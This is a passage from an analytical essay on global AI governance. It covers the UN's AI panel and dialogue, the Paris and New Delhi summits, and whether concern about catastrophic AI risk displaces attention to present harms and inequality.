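Russia made a last attempt to change the text on the day of adoption, when it and six other countries proposed an amendment to protect states from outside intervention and give precedence to talks between governments. UN DESA's *Pact for the Future* notes that this would in effect have reduced the role of civil society and companies. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reports that the Republic of the Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 UN members, responded with a motion not to vote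 on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus.

African governments led the defence of the Pact when Russia was trying to weaken it, which is better evidence of influence than a signature at Bletchley. But they were defending the Pact as a whole, and AI was a small part of it.

Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact. *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, from the American think tank CEPA, treats Argentina's decision as a sign of wide unease in the Global South about losing national autonomy. One country is weak evidence of this, especially after Africa had just voted the other way. Other critics thought the Compact too weak. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, civil society groups complained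 that each revision had made it vaguer and that it was not grounded firmly enough in human rights law.

### Resolution 79/325

Governments spent seven months, starting in January 2025, negotiating how the panel and the dialogue would work. In June, China and the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, said they could not support the draft. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that they wanted institutions whose priority was to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. They also wanted governments to take the lead, with little role for anyone else.

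The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members who serve for three years. The Assembly appoints them from a list recommended by the Secretary-General after an open call. The Secretary-General must seek expertise in AI and related fields and a balance of regions and sexes, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve.

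No more than two of the Panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an employer. Americans and Chinese can therefore hold at most four seats in total, despite their countries' dominance in computing power. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

The dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good conference, and the second for New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. Two co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, summarise what participants say. Governments do not have to agree to anything at the first session. They negotiate only around the second, when the co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on priorities for a review of the Compact in the Assembly's 2027–28 session.

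Both bodies have tight limits. The Panel may summarise existing research in one main report a year, plus shorter briefs if it chooses, but its reports must be "non-prescriptive", meaning they cannot tell governments what to do. It has no mandate to test models. Both bodies must draw their staff and funds from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which also have to cover travel support for participants from developing countries. A small island state that has a right to attend may therefore need a donor to pay for its travel. The Assembly did not commit to continuing either body after the review of the Compact.

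The military exclusion grew stricter during the talks. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only described the Compact as an agreement on non-military matters. The third stated that the resolution did not cover military AI. The fourth, from July, extended this exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the dialogue, and the final text kept this wording. As a result, neither body can deal with autonomous weapons, which concern both people who fear a loss of control over AI and people who live in war zones now.

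Developing countries won part of what they asked for. The Assembly made closing digital divides one of the dialogue's two stated purposes, alongside the UN's development goals, and put capacity gaps second on its list of seven themes. It also said the Panel and the dialogue should inform capacity-building. It left the work to existing UN agencies "within their respective mandates and resources" and did not create an institution to help governments draft laws.

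The outcome was also weaker than the Advisory Body's proposal, which included two meetings a year, quarterly research digests and special reports on emerging risks. The body had also suggested that governments use the dialogue to share information about serious AI incidents, which is not among the seven themes. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, nevertheless called the resolution a timely and substantive step when countries could agree on little else. That is fair, but governments agreed partly because the resolution demanded little of them. According to Kara (2025), in *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*, China welcomed the new bodies, while the United States was sceptical of strong central regulation and resisted binding constraints.

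### Do the UN texts neglect safety?

At Bletchley, governments described many present harms but planned work almost entirely on frontier AI. The UN's texts have the opposite imbalance. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears throughout them, but resolution 78/265 defines it so broadly that it includes being ethical, inclusive and "sustainable development oriented". A system could have all those qualities on paper and still help someone make a pathogen. The American resolution's list of safeguards, the Chinese resolution, the AI part of the Compact and resolution 79/325 do not mention loss of control, biological weapons or catastrophic risk.

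The imbalance was partly deliberate. The Advisory Body's members had heard from people who feared extinction, and wrote that they did not know whether a utopian or dystopian future was more likely. They chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks. They thought the world might need stronger institutions with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more acute. The Bletchley organisers gave a similar explanation when they said they were setting present harms aside without dismissing them.

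The UN neglects catastrophic risk less than its silence on the subject suggests. The Panel's mandate covers the non-military risks of AI, so its members can study loss of control whenever they think the evidence justifies it. The development of safe AI systems is the first of the dialogue's seven themes. Resolution 78/265 also contains practical measures for frontier models, including testing before release, whereas the Bletchley Declaration has no comparable measure against discrimination.

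Inequality did not gain much from the attention either. The UN texts discuss the AI divide far more than the Bletchley Declaration does, but the Compact came with no money, while Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI in Africa at the Bletchley summit. If we judge forums by funded commitments, the summit had done more for poor countries by September 2024 than the Compact, which was written partly on their behalf, even though critics had accused the summit of ignoring them.

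UN negotiators could have defended their priorities by arguing, as the British did in 2023, that other forums were already dealing with the remaining issues, but most UN members did not belong to those forums. The summits and safety institutes were working on frontier AI, and few UN officials had the expertise to compete with them. Yet the negotiators had struck out the clauses that would have brought the institutes' experts into a UN meeting. A health ministry in Malawi that wanted to know whether a new model was dangerous had no national safety institute to ask, and the UN had not yet provided an alternative.

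## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 to 2026

The summit series that began at Bletchley moved away from safety while governments were still negotiating the new UN bodies. France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India named its meeting a year later the AI Impact Summit. If concern about catastrophe had drawn attention away from inequality at Bletchley and Seoul, inequality should have received more attention once the hosts focused less on catastrophe.

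The two summits are an imperfect test because other things changed too. A new American administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and both hosts wanted investment in their own AI industries. The summits could therefore have neglected inequality for reasons unrelated to safety. But they can still show whether giving safety less priority was enough by itself to bring more attention to inequality.

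### The Paris statement

France hosted the Paris summit with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, an American think tank. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI, including in the Global South. In a speech published by the UN, Secretary-General Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

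Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They wrote of the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" and to help developing countries build AI capacity. They wanted to avoid market concentration and mentioned human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and working conditions. They also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN panel and dialogue, six months before the General Assembly settled how these would work. Present inequality was much more prominent in this statement than in the Bletchley Declaration.

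The signatories' practical plans were more modest. Some of them launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support projects on open data, computing power, auditing and training. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories on jobs. Such a network can measure job losses, among translators for example, but it does not retrain workers. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the ITU also announced a coalition on sustainable AI, according to UNEP.

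On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' earlier voluntary commitments. They promised more work on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They did not mention frontier models, loss of control or biological weapons, although the first International AI Safety Report had appeared a week earlier. CSIS found that discussion of these dangers continued mostly at side events.

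### Two refusals and a shared complaint

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement. The British minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a fellow peer that the government agreed with much of it but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

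The American government gave no specific reason for not supporting the statement. CSIS reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also mentions wide speculation about the language on diversity. Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. If these accounts are right, the American government disliked the inclusion agenda as well as the safety agenda, and the wording on inclusion helped lose the statement the support of the country with the most computing power.

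People who worried about catastrophe were also disappointed. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and named three subjects for the next one. He wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, partly by governing the supply of chips. He wanted governments to address security risks, from biological weapons to AI systems that act autonomously, and to check that companies followed their safety plans. He also wanted them to measure AI's effect on jobs and eventually ensure that everyone shares in its economic benefits.

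That last request concerns inequality, so Amodei was not asking for attention to catastrophic risk alone. His first request is harder to reconcile with narrowing the AI divide, because limits on chip supply widen the gap for any country subject to them.

Researchers concerned with present harms also criticised the Paris summit's statement. In *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025), David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute complained that it did not adequately address real-world harms. He thought the summit should have discussed access to computing power and fairer trade between large technology companies and smaller countries. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, welcomed the work on energy but thought words such as "inclusive" meant nothing without a shared definition.

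The two sides in the 2023 dispute therefore had much the same complaint. If they had been competing for a fixed amount of attention at the summit, one of them should have been satisfied. Much of the attention went instead to business, including a French announcement of more than €109 billion in AI investment.

### The Kigali declaration

In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, which produced the Africa Declaration on AI. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes the summit's outlook as more "techno-optimist" than that of earlier summits. The summit emphasised development and gave comparatively little attention to systemic risk, meaning harm that spreads through a whole economy or society.

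Judging by the declaration, African governments would use more influence to push a summit towards development, whereas the campaigners outside Bletchley had asked mainly for protection from harmful uses of AI.

Wiaterek and colleagues think that poorer countries have strong reasons of their own to care about safety, because they have fewer resources to absorb a shock. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the country about 2.4% of its annual output. They also cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their output, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. The percentage and the dollar amount cannot both be right, because Africa's output was well over $2 trillion that year, which makes $4.12 billion less than 0.2% of it. The Costa Rican attack is better evidence, although it did not depend on AI.

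They also argue that security can help a new technology spread. Kenyans trusted the mobile payment service M-PESA partly because it was secure, and many more people began to use it. This argument for safety is based on the interests of people alive now, in countries that want more AI.

### The New Delhi declaration

India held its summit from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in the series to take place in a developing country. The organisers chose people, planet and progress as its themes and set up seven working groups, whose subjects included skills, inclusion, trusted AI and access to computing resources.

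India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed it. The table compares the countries with those that signed in Paris.

| Region | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, with Russia | 33 | 36 |
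| South, East and South-East Asia | 8 | 14 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 13 |
| Africa | 7 | 12 |
| Central Asia and the Caucasus | 2 | 5 |
| Middle East | 1 | 5 |
| Oceania | 2 | 3 |
| North America | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 58 | 90 |

Europe's share of signatories fell from 57% in Paris to 40% in New Delhi, mostly because more Asian and Latin American countries joined. Africa's share barely changed, from 12% to 13%. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, signed in Paris but are not listed as endorsing the New Delhi declaration. Even so, four times as many African countries endorsed it as took part at Bletchley.

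Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counted references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations. They found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Paris count is probably too high because it seems to include the adjective "safe" and the title of the Bletchley summit, but the references clearly declined over the four summits. The next table compares what the Paris and New Delhi signatories wrote about inequality and safety.

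| Subject | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality and rights | Narrowing inequalities; human rights; gender equality | No mention of these; AI's benefits should be "shared by humanity" |
| The AI divide | Capacity-building for developing countries | Affordable access to AI resources for "all countries" |
| Corporate power | Avoiding market concentration | No mention |
| Work | Job observatories, working conditions, dialogue with workers | Training and reskilling |
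| Safety | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul; information integrity; transparency | "Secure and trusted" AI; shared testing tools |
| The UN | Support for the panel and the dialogue | No mention |

The words "safety", "inequalities", "human rights" and "gender" appear in the Paris text but not in the New Delhi text, and neither text mentions bias or discrimination. Attention therefore did not simply shift from safety to inequality. The gap between countries became more central because India made access to AI resources one of the summit's main subjects. Inequality within countries received less attention than in Paris, and much of that attention went to training people to use AI.

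In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) calls this a selective definition of democratisation. India sought more data and infrastructure for domestic companies while regulating AI very lightly, which Sinha thinks favours large technology firms and a few local businesses. The Global Network Initiative, which works with companies and civil society on digital rights, also wants democratisation to include electricity (a clinic without reliable power can make little use of an American model), a part in governance and accountability for harm.

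### Voluntary tools and company promises

The New Delhi signatories use "voluntary" ten times and "take note of" six times, but the initiatives they note are more specific than most of what earlier summits offered developing countries.

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes access to computing power, data and other basic resources. Twenty-five countries and international organisations have endorsed it, about a quarter as many as endorsed the main declaration. The Carnegie Endowment also describes MAITRI, a platform meant to connect governments and researchers to such resources so that each country does not have to start from scratch.

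The Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI for other countries to copy. Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's organisers at India's technology ministry, said a month after the summit that it had more than 80 examples from 30 countries (Swissnex, *'Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland'*). A health ministry in Ghana, for example, could use it to find a screening program that has worked elsewhere. A better measure than the number of examples would be whether any government has copied one.

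The Trusted AI Commons gathers tools and benchmarks for testing AI systems. Singh and colleagues report that the working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", so the signatories appear to have kept the project but dropped the contested word "safety" from its name.

Computing power is the scarcest of these resources and the most expensive to share. Abhishek Singh said that a shared facility for the Global South would need money from bodies such as the UN and the World Bank, and he hoped to have a framework ready for the next summit. In March 2026 the facility was therefore an unfunded proposal.

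Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed separate commitments to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Better testing in those languages could narrow the safety gap between their speakers and English speakers. The companies did not agree on how many languages to cover or on a deadline, and Singh and colleagues describe no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high. Tech Policy Press's *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means* argues that the commitments mainly serve the large-scale deployment of AI, with little regard for its harm to people or the environment.

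### What the attendance figures measure

About 600,000 people attended the New Delhi summit in person, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* by NeGD, the Indian government's digital governance agency. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares this with just over 1,000 participants in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, though the actual number at Bletchley was closer to 150.

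These figures measure different things. The people at Bletchley were invited delegates. In New Delhi, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of more than 500,000 visitors to an exhibition, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026). Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) also gives more than 500,000 but calls them "footfalls" over six days. "Footfalls" usually means entries, so a student who came on three days may be counted three times. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000.

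In Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026*, an Indian official counted 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial delegations, which would be a closer equivalent to the governments at Bletchley. By that count, the New Delhi summit was still much broader than Bletchley, though not thousands of times broader.

Most visitors had no chance to affect the declaration, because governments had nearly finished it before they arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened. It is almost identical to the final text, with a blank for the number of countries.

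A country can have influence without sending a large delegation. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that one participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" and attributed this to the summit's overlap with Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the declaration, and any objection from Beijing would have mattered more to the organisers than the views of everyone in a full exhibition hall.

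### Who set the programme

In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), Apar Gupta, founding director of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, used an analysis of the summit's 793 public events to see who had shaped the agenda. Government bodies were involved in organising about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%, which left about a quarter for everyone else.

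Prestige was distributed more unequally than these shares suggest. Company heads had their own roundtable, while labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no comparable platform. Gupta also found that words such as "innovation" and "scale" filled the programme, while "discrimination", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level sessions.

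Gupta calls the keyword analysis rough, and he published it the day before the summit opened, so it covers what organisers planned and not what speakers said. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), a participant's account, reports that discussions of safety concentrated on harms for which there is already evidence, including bias, online safety, lost jobs and damage to language and culture, which is a notable change from Bletchley. But market concentration, the subject that most threatened the sponsors, got the least attention. The participant found that almost everyone agreed a few companies should not control AI, but that speakers avoided the question of what to do about such concentration.

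Alanoca and Okolo describe the result as corporate capture, and cite Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office. Nelson welcomed the decision to let people attend without an invitation, but pointed out that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept important participants away. She also said that the main discussions excluded civil society organisations on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. She made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

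In *Global/India* (2026), Amnesty International likewise complained that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start". It argued that AI summits had been largely ineffective at advancing binding human rights protections. The AI Now Institute asked whether campaigners should attend at all, since they may achieve more by fighting for national laws or against a local data centre.

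Smaller meetings had excluded many of the same people, so limited attendance had caused only part of the problem, and opening the summits to more people did not solve it. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* argues that Bletchley, though exclusive, came closest to getting governments to commit to tangible requirements for technology companies. Sinha sees both Paris and New Delhi as trade events whose overriding aim was private investment. New Delhi succeeded by that measure, with more than $200 billion in investment announcements (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

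### The organisers' case

Indian officials say they opened the event on purpose. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the technology ministry, told participants that India wanted to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. A student from a provincial engineering college could hear speakers who would have been behind a security gate at Bletchley. This is a real educational benefit, but it gives her no say in policy.

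Abhishek Singh's stronger argument is that so many countries felt the process belonged to them because of the organisers' work in the months before the summit. The organisers held about 600 preliminary events, more than 100 of them abroad, and consulted governments, companies, academics and civil society on the agenda. The number of events shows effort, but without a record of which proposals the organisers adopted, outsiders cannot tell who influenced the result.

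India also persuaded the United States, China and Russia to support the same text at a time of severe rivalry. Singh and colleagues take this as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. India did choose the subject, which no African or Latin American government had been able to do at earlier summits in the series. But the broad support also reflects how little the signatories promised. Michael Kratsios, the American science adviser, told the same summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and the United States could endorse the declaration without changing that position.

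### A safety network led from the Global South

On 20 February, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched a research network at the summit. The programme called it the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records that the groups introduced it as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro and the Global Center for AI Governance.

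The founders announced five projects for the first year: multilingual tests for AI models, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods, and an assessment of AI tools for health workers. None is mainly about loss of control or biological weapons. The founders are applying the methods of AI safety to inequality by asking whether systems fail particular groups of people and how to detect those failures.

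Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the launch. Speakers of some African languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that misses the meaning could fail to recognise an emergency. A test in English would not reveal this failure, and a literal translation of that test might not either. Extending the work to more languages is also slow. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub, one of the groups at the launch, is working on 50.

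Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late", because the main safety institutions had formed without most developing countries. He also said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", a description that excludes most of Europe as well as Kenya.

The network can publish evidence and advise governments, but it cannot make a company fix a model. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology firm Cognizant, said at the launch that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. Procurement may be the founders' best way to put pressure on companies. A health ministry that will not buy a chatbot until it passes a test in the local language has some power over the seller, even in a country with no AI law.

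## Whether concern about catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms

The founders of the Global South research network think work on safety and work on inequality support each other, but many critics of the summits think the two compete. A June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, to which *Big bang, low bar* replies, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, every summit session on loss of control takes attention from people AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by biased software.

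### The distraction argument

The displacement claim depends on three premises: that attention and money for dealing with AI are limited, that talk of catastrophe uses up some that would otherwise have gone to present harms, and that people who suffer those harms get less protection as a result.

The premise about limits is true of a single meeting. An hour spent on loss of control at Bletchley could not also be spent on data labellers. Over several years the limit is looser, because governments can hire more staff and set up new bodies, as many have done since ChatGPT appeared.

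The other two premises need more evidence. A session on catastrophe might replace one on investment and leave the time spent on bias unchanged. People also don't always lose protection when an issue gets less attention, since a court can apply a discrimination law to a lender's software even if ministers are not discussing the subject.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed what they call the Distraction Argument from articles, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from the harm AI does today. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies turn public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. They asked whether each effect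 exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They found little support for the causal links. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than fear of extinction. Technology executives already had power and money, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

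Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument's claims are largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. A company could talk only about systems that do not exist yet and play down the harm its current products do. Developers may also face a technical trade-off, because removing biased and toxic material from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

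The paper clarifies the argument but is a weaker test of it. Most of its examples are American, and a few laws on deepfakes don't show how many more laws politicians would have passed if nobody had worried about extinction. The paper's source is also not neutral, since one author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. One of the examples is also out of date, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing its measures on both bias and frontier safety.

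Swoboda and colleagues defend Bletchley's agenda by comparing it with climate summits, which put global warming ahead of air pollution and habitat loss. The comparison is only partly convincing, because biased AI is often an international problem. A bank in Ghana may use an American model, and Ghana's parliament has little control over how the developer trained it.

One version of the displacement claim, from the Global South, concerns investment. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither warnings of catastrophe nor the usual lists of immediate harms describe the dangers to the Global South well. It argues that rich groups in the North that talk about existential risk draw more capital into the digital economy, while people in poorer countries bear the injustices that come with it. This argument has the same difficulty as the one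 about hype, because investors had plenty of other reasons to invest in AI.

The same article cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the near-term risks it lists are cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, not poverty or exploited labour. So removing catastrophe from a British agenda might only make room for other British concerns, without helping a content moderator in Nairobi.

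### Three experiments on the public

The best direct evidence on attention is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

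Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

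Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

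| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference in points | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
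| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, although only one of the increases was statistically significant after correction. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen.

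The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harm in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not fall in the larger third experiment. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely among Americans. But half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and none in the third were. A small distracting effect is therefore still possible among British readers, whose government chose the subject of the Bletchley summit.

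Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. A few alarming headlines did not change that order. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

Some readers have taken the results further than the researchers did. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the results as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In a statement published by the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

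### From survey respondents to diplomats

The experiments tested whether people worry less about one danger after reading about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the results are evidence against the simple theory that concern about one danger distracts individuals from another, but do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

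Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study could rate every risk higher, but summit organisers have to divide limited time between subjects. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Participants read only five headlines, once, whereas an official may hear from the same companies and advisers for months.

Diplomats also follow instructions. A delegate from Jakarta may care a great deal about content moderators and still spend two days on model testing because her ministry sent her to negotiate about that. How she spends her time then depends on how the ministry chose its priorities, and an experiment on the public provides little evidence about that choice.

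Officials differ from most survey respondents in two ways that make concern about catastrophe less likely to displace their concern about present harms. They know more about the subject, so a few frightening texts should affect them less. Many also serve politicians who need the votes of people worried about jobs and misinformation.

The roundtables on frontier risks at Bletchley took up time that the host could have given to discrimination. But Sunak might not have held an AI summit at all without those risks, and then discrimination would have received no more attention. The later summits also don't fit the idea that a fixed amount of attention is divided between the two concerns, since by New Delhi the signatories had dropped both "safety" and "inequalities" from their declaration.

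### News, searches and grants

If catastrophe had crowded out other subjects in public debate, it should take up a large share of the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could mention several kinds of risk.

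| Risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic risks, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk did. The share of articles mentioning existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa. African outlets wrote more than outlets in any other region about what the researchers call societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception.

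These figures count against the idea that catastrophe dominated the news, but they have gaps. The study gives only totals for almost three years, so it doesn't show whether articles about bias became scarcer when fear of extinction surged in 2023. It leaves out the French, Portuguese and Arabic press, which matters a good deal in Africa. Allaham and colleagues also report no share for risks to do with power and social structure, a category that covers one of the critics' main complaints, because the language model they used to sort the articles performed too poorly on it.

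*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that news outlets concentrate on tangible harm to society, while research papers often approach risk through technical failures. Misinformation ranked seventh among the risks in a large collection of academic papers but was more prominent in the news. Ministers who take advice mainly from technical researchers could therefore hear less about some present harms than newspaper readers do.

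Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It reports that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction do not hold public attention, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from present harms. They could still do so at the summits, however, because heads of government can take up a subject that does not engage the public.

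Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on trends over time from a 2023 analysis of Google searches, policies and grants. It compares searches after concern about extinction surged in spring 2023 with searches in the months between ChatGPT's release and that surge. Searches increased for 11 of 14 topics associated with present harms, including algorithmic bias and the Algorithmic Justice League. They decreased for lethal autonomous weapons, the Alan Turing Institute and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

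Searches for almost every AI topic were growing at the time, so the analysis also estimates the effect of interest in existential risk separately from that of interest in AI generally. The estimated effect was clearly different from zero for only four topics. It was positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and negative for copyright and "AI ethics". The author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction, called this evidence weak. It suggests that arguing about extinction brought some critics more attention, while perhaps slightly reducing attention to their field.

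The grants grew too. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, months after the warnings about extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's yearly support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. This is a small sample of two organisations, both led by famous critics, and foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. Lesser-known groups, especially outside the United States, may have done worse.

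### What the International AI Safety Report covers

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley is a more direct test of whether a focus on safety pushes out inequality. This would be most likely in a report like this one, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and for which Britain's safety institute provided the secretariat. Yet *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the version presented in Seoul, already covered the labour market, the concentration of AI companies and the "AI Divide".

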